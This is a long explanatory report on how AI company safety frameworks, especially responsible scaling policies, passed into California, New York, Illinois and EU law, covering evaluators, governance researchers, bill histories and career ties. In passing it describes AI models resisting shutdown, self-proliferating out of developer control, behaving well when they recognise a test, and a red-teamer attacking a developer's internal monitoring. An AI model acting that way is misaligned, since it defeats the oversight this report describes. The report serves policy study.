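# How think tanks and lab-adjacent researchers carried AI company safety policies into law

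## The organisations, company policies and laws involved

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first such law in the United States in 2025. New York and Illinois followed, and the European Union addresses much of the same subject matter through its AI Act and an attached code of practice. The central duty is similar in all of these places. A developer must write down how it tests its models for severe risks and guards against them, and must publish at least part of what it writes.

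Companies began voluntarily publishing that document, a frontier safety framework, in 2023, before the laws existed. A few people outside the companies, who tested AI models or studied how to govern them, contributed a good deal to the plan for these frameworks. Some of them, and organisations close to them, later proposed bills, advised legislators or drafted rules. Observers disagree about how much they influenced the law and how independent they were of the companies it regulates.

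### From a proposal to a statute

In its simplest form, the process starts when an evaluator describes a kind of company safety policy. A company then adopts one, and a legislature later makes such policies compulsory.

METR, called ARC Evals until December 2023, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up its models until those protections improve. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023. In the announcement, it credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework that had inspired the policy. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB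 53), of September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. In the bill's findings, as recorded in the AI-law database AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature states that the major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

The idea of responsible scaling reached a legislator's office before the public could read a full account of it. In mid-September 2023, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced a California bill, SB 294, that would require AI labs to "practice responsible scaling". The announcement came before Anthropic's policy and before METR's page, which is dated 26 September, a week after the policy. The release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, named the Alignment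 Research Center (ARC), then the parent body of ARC Evals, as a group consulted on the bill, and quoted ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, in support.

Publication order is therefore a poor guide to who got the idea from whom. Anthropic's acknowledgement is better evidence because a company gains little by crediting others for its own policy, although a link to an outside nonprofit does give the policy some credibility.

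### What a framework contains

METR's page lists five parts of a safety policy. The limits are the test results that would show it is unsafe to keep scaling; later documents mostly call them capability thresholds. The protections are the safeguards the developer needs to contain the risk. The evaluation procedures are meant to catch early warnings that a model is nearing a limit. The response is what the developer will do, including pausing, if a model passes a limit before the protections are ready. Accountability covers how outsiders can check that the developer is following the policy, and how the developer may change it.

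METR's example of biological weapons shows how the parts work together. The developer commits to dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. If the model can do that, the developer needs safeguards reliable enough that no user can get that help, and security strong enough that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. It must not deploy the model, even to its own staff, without those safeguards. If its security falls short, it must lock down the weights as well as it can and stop developing further models with such capabilities until its security is strong enough.

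SB 53 has a longer list of ten topics, including thresholds, mitigations, third-party risk assessment, security for model weights, incident handling, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. But the statute only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the law does not specify which standards or methods a company must choose, but does hold the company to whatever it has written. METR's pause is not among the ten topics, so a developer could apparently comply with a framework that contains no promise to pause.

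California also set its own, much lower threshold for catastrophic risk. The first version of the company's policy, Anthropic (2023), gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

Frameworks also keep changing. Anthropic built the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* around AI Safety Levels. In the contents list of version 3.1 (2026), these levels appear only in an appendix, and the largest section concerns risk reports and their external review. A law that requires a company to follow its framework therefore depends on a document that the company can rewrite. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material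 change.

### The types of organisation

Third-party evaluators test developers' models or audit their practices. METR published pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to find weaknesses. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in testing models for deception, such as pursuing a hidden goal. Evaluators depend on developers to grant them access.

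Governance research groups write papers and legal analysis. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, began at the University of Oxford and studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, does legal research and comments on draft bills. A typical example of this work is *Congress Should Do Something*, in which Bullock (2026) judges the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework so far, but still harmful on balance as written. Bullock objects to its sweeping preemption, which would override state AI laws.

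Advocacy groups campaign for particular bills. Encode, a group founded by students, works on AI safety and the protection of young people. It backed both SB 53 and its failed predecessor, SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit, backed SB 1047. The Secure AI Project, which promotes state legislation on severe AI risks, backed SB 53. Unlike the other three, Economic Security California Action focuses on economic inequality and corporate power. It backed both bills.

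The regulated companies are AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The public bodies involved are legislatures, governors, the European Commission with its AI Office, and the agencies that receive companies' reports (in California, the Office of Emergency Services). The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with developers.

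These labels describe organisations' main work, and people often move between them. Chris Painter, whom METR thanked on its 2023 page for help with framing and language, testified to the US Senate as METR's president in September 2026. Lab-adjacent researchers are people who are not employed by any developer but have ties to one through past work, co-authorship, funding, access or advice.

### How a bill moves in California

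A California bill needs a legislator to carry it, who is called the author. The sponsor is an outside group that proposes the bill and works for its passage. In Washington, "sponsor" means the legislator, and bill-tracking websites use it that way for California bills too. Senator Wiener authored SB 294, SB 1047 and SB 53.

SB 294 was an intent bill, which announced a policy and invited comment but could not move through the ordinary process at that stage of the year. An ordinary bill goes to committees in the house where it starts, and committee staff write an analysis before each hearing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 2 April 2024, identifies the version under discussion as that of 20 March and summarises what the bill would do. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 sets out existing law and then the bill's changes.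 Analyses usually also name a bill's sponsors and list its supporters and opponents, so they are among the best public records of who backed a bill at a given date.

Each round of amendments produces a new dated version of a bill, and a provision can be added and later removed without appearing in the final statute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine texts and shows that SB 53's requirement to hire an outside evaluator was added in July 2025 and removed before the bill went to the governor.

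After a floor vote, the second house repeats the process, and if it amends the bill, the first house must agree to the changes. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) reports that SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, passed the Senate on 28 May and passed the Assembly on 12 September. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the bill became law on 29 September.

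The governor can also veto a bill, which is why the last weeks of a session attract lobbying. SB 1047 passed the Assembly 49–15 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and then the Senate 29–9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported in late August that Anthropic had addressed its letter on the amended bill to Newsom, while the legislature still had until the end of the month to pass it.

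New York's governor can agree to sign a bill in return for changes, which the legislature then passes as a separate "chapter amendment". According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul has altered roughly one in seven bills this way. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was one of them. The final text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the article that the legislature first passed and replaces it with a new one.

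### How an EU code of practice differs

The EU's AI Act is a binding statute that states duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and the code of practice spells out how a company might meet them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared in a process open to many stakeholders. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which calls for frontier safety frameworks, concerns only the few companies whose models the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

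A company that signs the code can show compliance with the Act by following it. The Act still binds a company that refuses to sign, which must then prove compliance in some other way. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must do this for transparency and copyright.

The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, confirmed that the code was adequate, but no parliament voted on its wording. The experts who drafted it therefore had more direct control over the text than the sponsor of a California bill has, though the code has less legal force than a statute.

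### The texts in order

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law is the first in the country to require annual independent audits, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Apart from the audit requirement, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine finds the same "core regulatory template" in all three states (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

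Later that month Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act with support from both parties. The bill's requirements include independent audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, adds that the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that by mid-September none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

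| Date | Text | What it is, and what became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's responsible scaling policy | First company policy of its kind; voluntary |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Safety duties for developers of the most powerful models; passed, then vetoed |
| 10 July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Voluntary means of showing compliance with the AI Act |
| 29 September 2025 | California SB 53 | First US frontier AI law; requires published frameworks |
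| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Signed; replaced by an amended text on 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Signed; adds annual independent audits from 2028 |
| 23 July 2026 | Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced and sent to two House committees; no floor vote by mid-September 2026 |

CSIS sees a pattern in which the more demanding state bills failed and the modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. That seems right, but resemblance to industry practice cannot be the whole explanation. Senator Scott Wiener's office had also described SB 1047 as a set of basic precautions "in line with industry-leading best practices", and that bill failed.

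### Coining, spreading, advising and writing

The claim that a group "shaped" a law can mean any of four things, and people often treat evidence for one as proof of another.

METR's page credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design of responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic's thanks to ARC Evals support that account. Together they are good evidence of who coined the concept, meaning who named it and first worked it out, but almost no evidence of who chose the wording of SB 53 two years later.

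Someone other than the coiner can spread a term or practice by getting others to adopt it. The British government promoted "responsible capability scaling" in 2023, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* presents the company's policy as a response. According to CSIS, 20 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. By February 2025, METR's list of published policies covered eight companies, including Amazon, Meta and OpenAI.

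Advising means telling the people in charge of a text what it should contain, while they are free to ignore the advice. ARC advised on SB 294. Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its harms, but he vetoed the bill. In a release from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters thanks "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for helping to improve the FRONTIER Act. Such thanks show that somebody had access, but not which sentences changed as a result.

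In this report, writing a law or code means choosing its words. The writers of the EU code are known because the Commission appointed them. In California, the legislator named as a bill's author is responsible for it and the state's Legislative Counsel puts it into legal form, but sponsors often supply draft language, and the public record seldom shows who proposed a given sentence. Scott Singer, who co-wrote the account of SB 53 cited above, was a lead writer of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned after the veto. SB 53 draws on that report, but helping to write it does not make Singer a writer of the statute.

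California's SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's 2023 announcement had called its policy a series of "technical and organizational protocols". The phrase may have been borrowed, but it is ordinary enough that two drafters could have arrived at it separately. New York's final text repeats California's whole definition word for word, as does the version of SB 315 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Whoever wrote California's definition therefore wrote part of the law of three states, perhaps without speaking to anyone in the other two.

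## How the terms were coined

Most of the vocabulary in these laws goes back to four documents from 2023. Two are long papers from May and July, each with more than twenty authors. The other two, published a week apart in September, are Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy and a post by METR, then called ARC Evals, explaining what such a policy should contain. People had discussed the ideas, and in one case had already run the tests, before anyone published a definition.

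### Dangerous capability evaluations

By early 2023 developers already tested models for bias, truthfulness and toxic language. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, observed that very few tests measured a model's potential to cause harm on a vast scale. By "extreme" they meant something like tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable political upheaval. They proposed two kinds of evaluation for such risks. A dangerous capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as exploiting software flaws or giving usable instructions for building a weapon. An alignment evaluation measures whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting shutdown.

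"Model evaluation for extreme risks" listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is in a test) and self-proliferation (getting out of its developer's control and running copies of itself elsewhere). The paper's rule of thumb was that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities were enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it turned out to be misaligned. The developer would then need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of good behaviour before releasing it.

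Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to govern decisions from before training until after release. Before a large training run, the developer would test earlier or smaller models and try to forecast what the new one could do. It would repeat the tests during the run, and a worrying result should delay or pause training. The developer could then study the cause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Before release, the results would feed a risk assessment that could block the release or change its terms. Testing would continue afterwards, because users discover new abilities and the developer keeps updating the model. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted developers to report results to outsiders and to match their security to what the tests found.

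They end with four short recommendations to governments: track dangerous capabilities, invest in outside evaluators, require external audits of highly capable models, and include evaluations in the rules on deployment. A requirement similar to the audit proposal did not appear in an American statute until 2026, in Illinois.

The phrase is a little older than the paper. Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants in a February 2023 workshop on dangerous capabilities evaluations, which Jade Leung of OpenAI helped to organise. They also report that ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before either model's wider release. So a nonprofit working with two developers was already doing these evaluations before the paper defined them and gave them a place in decision-making. *FUSE* (2026), a later paper on testing methods, credits Shevlane's group with the framework and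 a second group with making it operational. Mary Phuong, who led the second group, was also an author of the 2023 paper.

The authors acknowledged that the tests had limits. Nobody can test for a danger that nobody has thought of, and a model that recognises a test might behave well on purpose. They also worried that developers would train models to pass the tests, which they compared to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

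### Frontier AI and the case for regulating it

Shevlane and colleagues had used "frontier" loosely, for novel models near or beyond the ability of the best existing ones. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, turned the word into a category for regulators. Frontier AI models, in their definition, are highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model is one that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks.)

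The word "could" matters because many of the duties they proposed would apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, but it also makes the definition hard to enforce. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for a regulation and suggested computing power as a first stand-in, with a figure of 10^26 operations in a footnote. SB 53 later set its threshold at the same number.

They argued that regulators would have to look at how AI models are developed. Most existing and proposed rules covered only particular settings, such as policing or critical infrastructure, and would miss dangers that first appeared elsewhere. Dangerous abilities could appear without warning in a general-purpose model, and developers had no reliable way to stop users from getting at them. Such models also spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. Within a week of Meta announcing LLaMA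 in February 2023, for instance, users had posted its weights online in violation of its access terms.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks: processes for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing (including disclosure duties and whistleblower protections), and mechanisms to make developers comply. They thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and discussed letting a supervisory authority punish violations, or requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. SB 53 includes disclosure duties and whistleblower protections but no licensing requirement.

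They also outlined minimum standards for developers, including risk assessments that draw on dangerous capability evaluations, scrutiny by outside experts, and fixed protocols for how a developer may deploy a model given its assessed risk. Those protocols are close to the core of a responsible scaling policy, which no company had until about two months later.

Employees of the companies in question had a large part in both papers.

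| Authors by employer | Evaluation paper, May 2023 | Regulation paper, July 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 1 |
| Cohere (its research arm) | 0 | 1 |
| Universities, think tanks, nonprofits, law firms | 8 | 17 |
| Total | 21 | 24 |

The July figures count only people whose sole affiliation was a developer, so they leave out Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, who also listed OpenAI, and Yonadav Shavit of Harvard, who did the work while a contractor for OpenAI. A headcount also understates OpenAI's part because two of the three people credited on the title page with the fullest contribution, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, were from OpenAI. The third was Markus Anderljung of GovAI. Their contribution covered writing, research, convening and setting the paper's direction. The title page also carries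 a warning that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an employer. The table is therefore good evidence of who took part, including the seven people who signed both papers, but not of what any company wanted.

### Responsible scaling policies

Anthropic published its policy a week before METR published its explanation, but both texts indicate that the idea went from METR to Anthropic. In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals", and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". METR acknowledged Christiano, Chris Painter and Holden Karnofsky, but did not credit Anthropic with the idea. It cited Anthropic's blog post only in a footnote, as one of several places where people were discussing responsible scaling.

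That footnote also cites a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary. Anthropic named emerging government proposals in the UK, EU and US as a second inspiration for its policy. CSIS describes the later consensus on safety frameworks as a "complex coevolution between governments and companies", and that description already fits events in September 2023.

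ARC Evals contributed the general idea and also advised on the tests. One of Anthropic's two triggers for stricter safeguards was early signs that a model could replicate itself without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50 per cent success rate on a set of test tasks. Anthropic developed these evaluations in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals, which specialised in such tests.

The five parts of METR's scheme (limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability) all have counterparts in Anthropic's text. For limits and protections, Anthropic created AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covers systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the models of the day, including Claude 2, which might give some weapons-related information but too unreliably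 to be much use. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or passes the replication trigger.

Each level required containment measures to protect the stored model and deployment measures to control its use. An evaluation protocol set out when to test. Anthropic would pause training if a model's abilities were about to outstrip the containment measures. For accountability, Anthropic made procedural commitments, including a formal process for changing the levels.

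The biosafety analogy was weaker at the top of the scale, because the highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens and the higher AI levels would deal with systems that nobody had built. Anthropic called this "building the airplane while flying it" and left ASL-4 undefined, promising to define its warning signs before training any ASL-3 model.

Besides giving figures for deaths and damage, Version 1.0's definition of catastrophic risk required that an AI model cause the harm directly and that the harm would not have happened without it. The policy did not cover damage through broader social processes, in which AI plays only an indirect part.

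METR was open about wanting voluntary policies to lead to law. It wrote that they could happen quickly and "provide a testbed for processes and techniques" that would help later evaluation-based regulation to work. In the sequence it sketched, more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and outsiders would compare and criticise the results while companies learned from following their own rules. Regulators could later draw on the tested practices and hire the people who had carried them out. METR thought outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers set for themselves, so it did not expect the law simply to copy the companies' policies.

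The post included the hope about regulation from the start, but some readers feared that ARC Evals was offering these policies as a good substitute for regulation. On 26 October 2023, ARC Evals revised the passage to say more firmly that voluntary commitments will not contain the risks adequately and that policymakers should not treat them as a replacement for rules.

### If-then commitments and safety cases

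In a responsible scaling policy, a developer promises to have particular safeguards in place if a model has particular capabilities. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their frameworks, credits Karnofsky with setting out frameworks in terms of "if-then commitments", and Anthropic now describes its original policy in the same words.

A conditional promise to halt is attractive because people who disagree about the danger can still agree to it. Someone who thinks catastrophe is near gets a halt when the warning signs appear, and someone who thinks the worry is overblown expects that the halt will never come. METR made this argument in 2023 but said it holds only if the evaluations are accurate enough. A test that misses the dangerous ability won't trigger the halt, while constant false alarms would commit the sceptic to costly halts that aren't needed.

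"Safety case" is a much older term. In industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, it means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The term was later borrowed for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a GovAI paper, cites both an article on safety-case method from the engineering journal *Safety and Reliability* and two newer works on safety cases for AI.

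Anthropic adopted the method in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024. Instead of running tests fixed in advance, the company would make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from a threshold. This helps because fixed tests go out of date and can miss new risks. But in the older industries an outside regulator usually reviews the case, while under a voluntary policy the company judges its own. Anthropic seems to accept this point, since in version 3.0 it recommends that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

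### What other companies kept

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* first compared these documents in August 2024, when there were three: Anthropic's, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The newest version, from December 2025, covers twelve. Eight other companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit or later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

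The name "responsible scaling policy" hardly spread. Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic uses it, while seven have "frontier" in their documents' titles. Meta was one of the seven, but by October 2026 it had renamed its document the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, according to the references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). The contents spread further than the name, though unevenly.

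| Element in METR's comparison | Frameworks with it, of 12 | Missing from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Set timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
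| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

These counts record whether a framework addresses a topic, so they are a poor measure of how strict it is. But the elements every company kept are the easiest to satisfy. All three 2024 policies had conditions for halting development, while four of the twelve lacked them. Three of the twelve had no capability thresholds, so they had nothing to trigger an if-then commitment.

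The range of dangers also narrowed. Of the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed, METR finds that the frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR does not list political strategy among the threats. Autonomous replication, on which ARC Evals had built its reputation, appears by name only in the framework of Magic, a small coding company. Anthropic had downgraded it in version 2.0, so that passing the test would lead to further evaluation instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. The company had concluded that the level of ability it first chose did not warrant those safeguards.

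Company policies gave alignment evaluations a smaller role than capability evaluations. Google DeepMind covers misalignment, and some other companies look for deceptive behaviour or loss of control, but the thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. Likewise, the passage of the EU Code that METR reproduces requires signatories to define their risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and lets them add a model's propensities. This is understandable, since Shevlane and colleagues had predicted that comprehensive alignment evaluations would be the hardest to build.

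Companies have also kept loosening the texts since publishing them. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions and found 306 cases in which an existing commitment changed materially. In 230 of them, or 75 per cent, the company had weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, and later dropped the number. Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

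Readers often could not have learned of such changes from the companies' own announcements. Companies did not clearly mention 64 per cent of material changes (new commitments included), or 30 per cent if a vague reference to the general topic counts as a mention. These exact percentages call for some caution, because a language model did the first round of coding and Zhu settled the disputed cases without a second human to check them. The finding that weakening predominated is more certain, because it held whichever company Zhu left out.

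### The end of the unilateral pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the end of that pledge in 2026, but the company had begun to loosen it in 2024. Zhu's comparison of the versions shows that version 2.0 replaced the general commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the required safeguards were ready. Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's account of the revision that identified this change. In the changelog, Anthropic instead describes itself as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A narrower pause commitment, covering the training of models that would need ASL-3 security, remained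 through version 2.2.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, notes that the first version of the policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

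Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed the unilateral commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the demanding safeguards are recommendations. It still promises to delay highly capable models if it has clear evidence of a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show their models are safe, it also promises to delay until it matches them. Anthropic itself judges whether either condition is met.

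The main reason it gave was a collective action problem. If one developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This is a marked change from version 1.0, in which Anthropic ruled out, in a footnote, measuring its own models against other companies' dangerous ones, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

The policy also had practical problems. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies did not show that the risk was high. METR had flagged this weakness in if-then commitments in 2023. Some safeguards for the higher levels might also be impossible for one company to build without government help.

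METR had also foreseen the competitive problem. Its post allowed a developer to include an exception for cases where rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and other remedies had failed. But a company using the exception was to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. The Risk Reports in Version 3.0 are a partial equivalent. Anthropic will publish them every three to six months and must explain in them why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks.

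Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later came to accept it. They think a company should admit its constraints rather than leave in place a promise it would probably break, and that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. They still expect the change to make deployment of models with unacceptable risks more likely, and note that under the new reporting the company is largely "grading its own homework". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers thought that Anthropic had broken its commitments. The 2023 text partly supports both reactions, because it included the exception but also used the word "commit" in a sentence that did not mention the exception.

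By February 2026 California's law, SB 53, was in force and New York had signed its own. Anthropic counts this as a success, since getting governments to require such frameworks was "exactly what our RSP had set out to do". In explaining why it dropped the pause, Anthropic did not suggest that the laws had made it unnecessary. It complained that government action had been slow, and SB 53 had never required a pause.

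The terms in Anthropic's voluntary policy have since diverged from those in the laws it must follow. The company now uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and says in a footnote that it handles the definitions in laws like SB 53 elsewhere. That separate document is the Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu counts four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, the first three of which Anthropic has withdrawn from public view.

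## Careers, co-authorship and funding

Within a year of the two 2023 papers on dangerous capability evaluations and frontier AI, two of their authors held senior posts in government institutes that test AI models. Jade Leung, who co-wrote both papers while at OpenAI, went to the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In April 2024 the US Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the first paper and developed much of the idea of responsible scaling, as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

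People who change jobs take ideas and contacts with them. Co-authored papers and grants also connect developers, research groups and governments. All of these connections leave some public record that a researcher can count.

### Career moves

| Person | Earlier post | Later post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK AI Safety Institute |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK AI Safety Institute |
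| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center (ARC) | US AI Safety Institute, from April 2024 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, until October 2024 | Founder of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of developers |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker | Anthropic |
| Jason Matheny | Founding director of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University | White House, 2021–2022; president of RAND, a large policy research organisation, from July 2022 |
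| Benjamin Buchanan | CSET | White House |
| Yo Shavit | OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, 2026 |

The people who joined the safety institutes gained no power to make rules. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies without regulatory powers that focused on safety evaluations. The American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff, so Christiano's appointment probably mattered a good deal to how it tested models, but the appointment is weak evidence about who wrote any law.

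Until the government hired him, Christiano was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the company's directors. Matheny had been another trustee.

METR thanked Karnofsky in its 2023 explanation of responsible scaling policies. He later joined Anthropic and led the development of version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the unilateral pause, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* He is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. Brundage moved in the opposite direction, from OpenAI to the nonprofit AVERI. He signed the July 2023 paper as an OpenAI employee, and Transformer mentions AVERI alongside METR as a body that could review Anthropic's safety claims.

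Matheny went from CSET to the White House, where he led policy on technology and national security, and then to RAND, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography *Jason Matheny*. While in government, he hired Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reconstructs that appointment from personnel records that the newspaper got through a freedom of information request.

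This list cannot show how common such moves are, because it includes only people already known for them. A proper count would start from a complete group, such as everyone who signed the two papers, and record each person's employer year by year. Those employment histories can be hard to establish. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes Ryan Greenblatt as chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, while METR lists Greenblatt among its technical staff. METR's list has no dates, so Greenblatt may have changed jobs or held both posts at once.

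### Measuring ties through shared papers

Author lists are more complete than career records. A paper lists all its authors and usually their employers, so a researcher can build a network from a set of papers and measure each organisation's position in it.

The network starts with two kinds of node, authors and employers, and a line from each author to the employer listed on the paper. The researcher then removes the authors and draws a line between any two organisations whose staff co-authored a paper. The researcher can also weight each line, for example by the number of papers the two organisations share.

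The table lists seven of the organisations behind the two 2023 papers as examples. It names one author for each organisation, because one affiliated author is enough for an organisation to appear on a paper.

| Organisation | Evaluation paper, May 2023 | Regulation paper, July 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Lewis Ho | Lewis Ho |
| OpenAI | Jade Leung | Jade Leung |
| GovAI | Markus Anderljung | Markus Anderljung |
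| Anthropic | Jack Clark | none |
| ARC | Paul Christiano | none |
| Microsoft | none | Eric Horvitz |
| Cohere | none | Sara Hooker |

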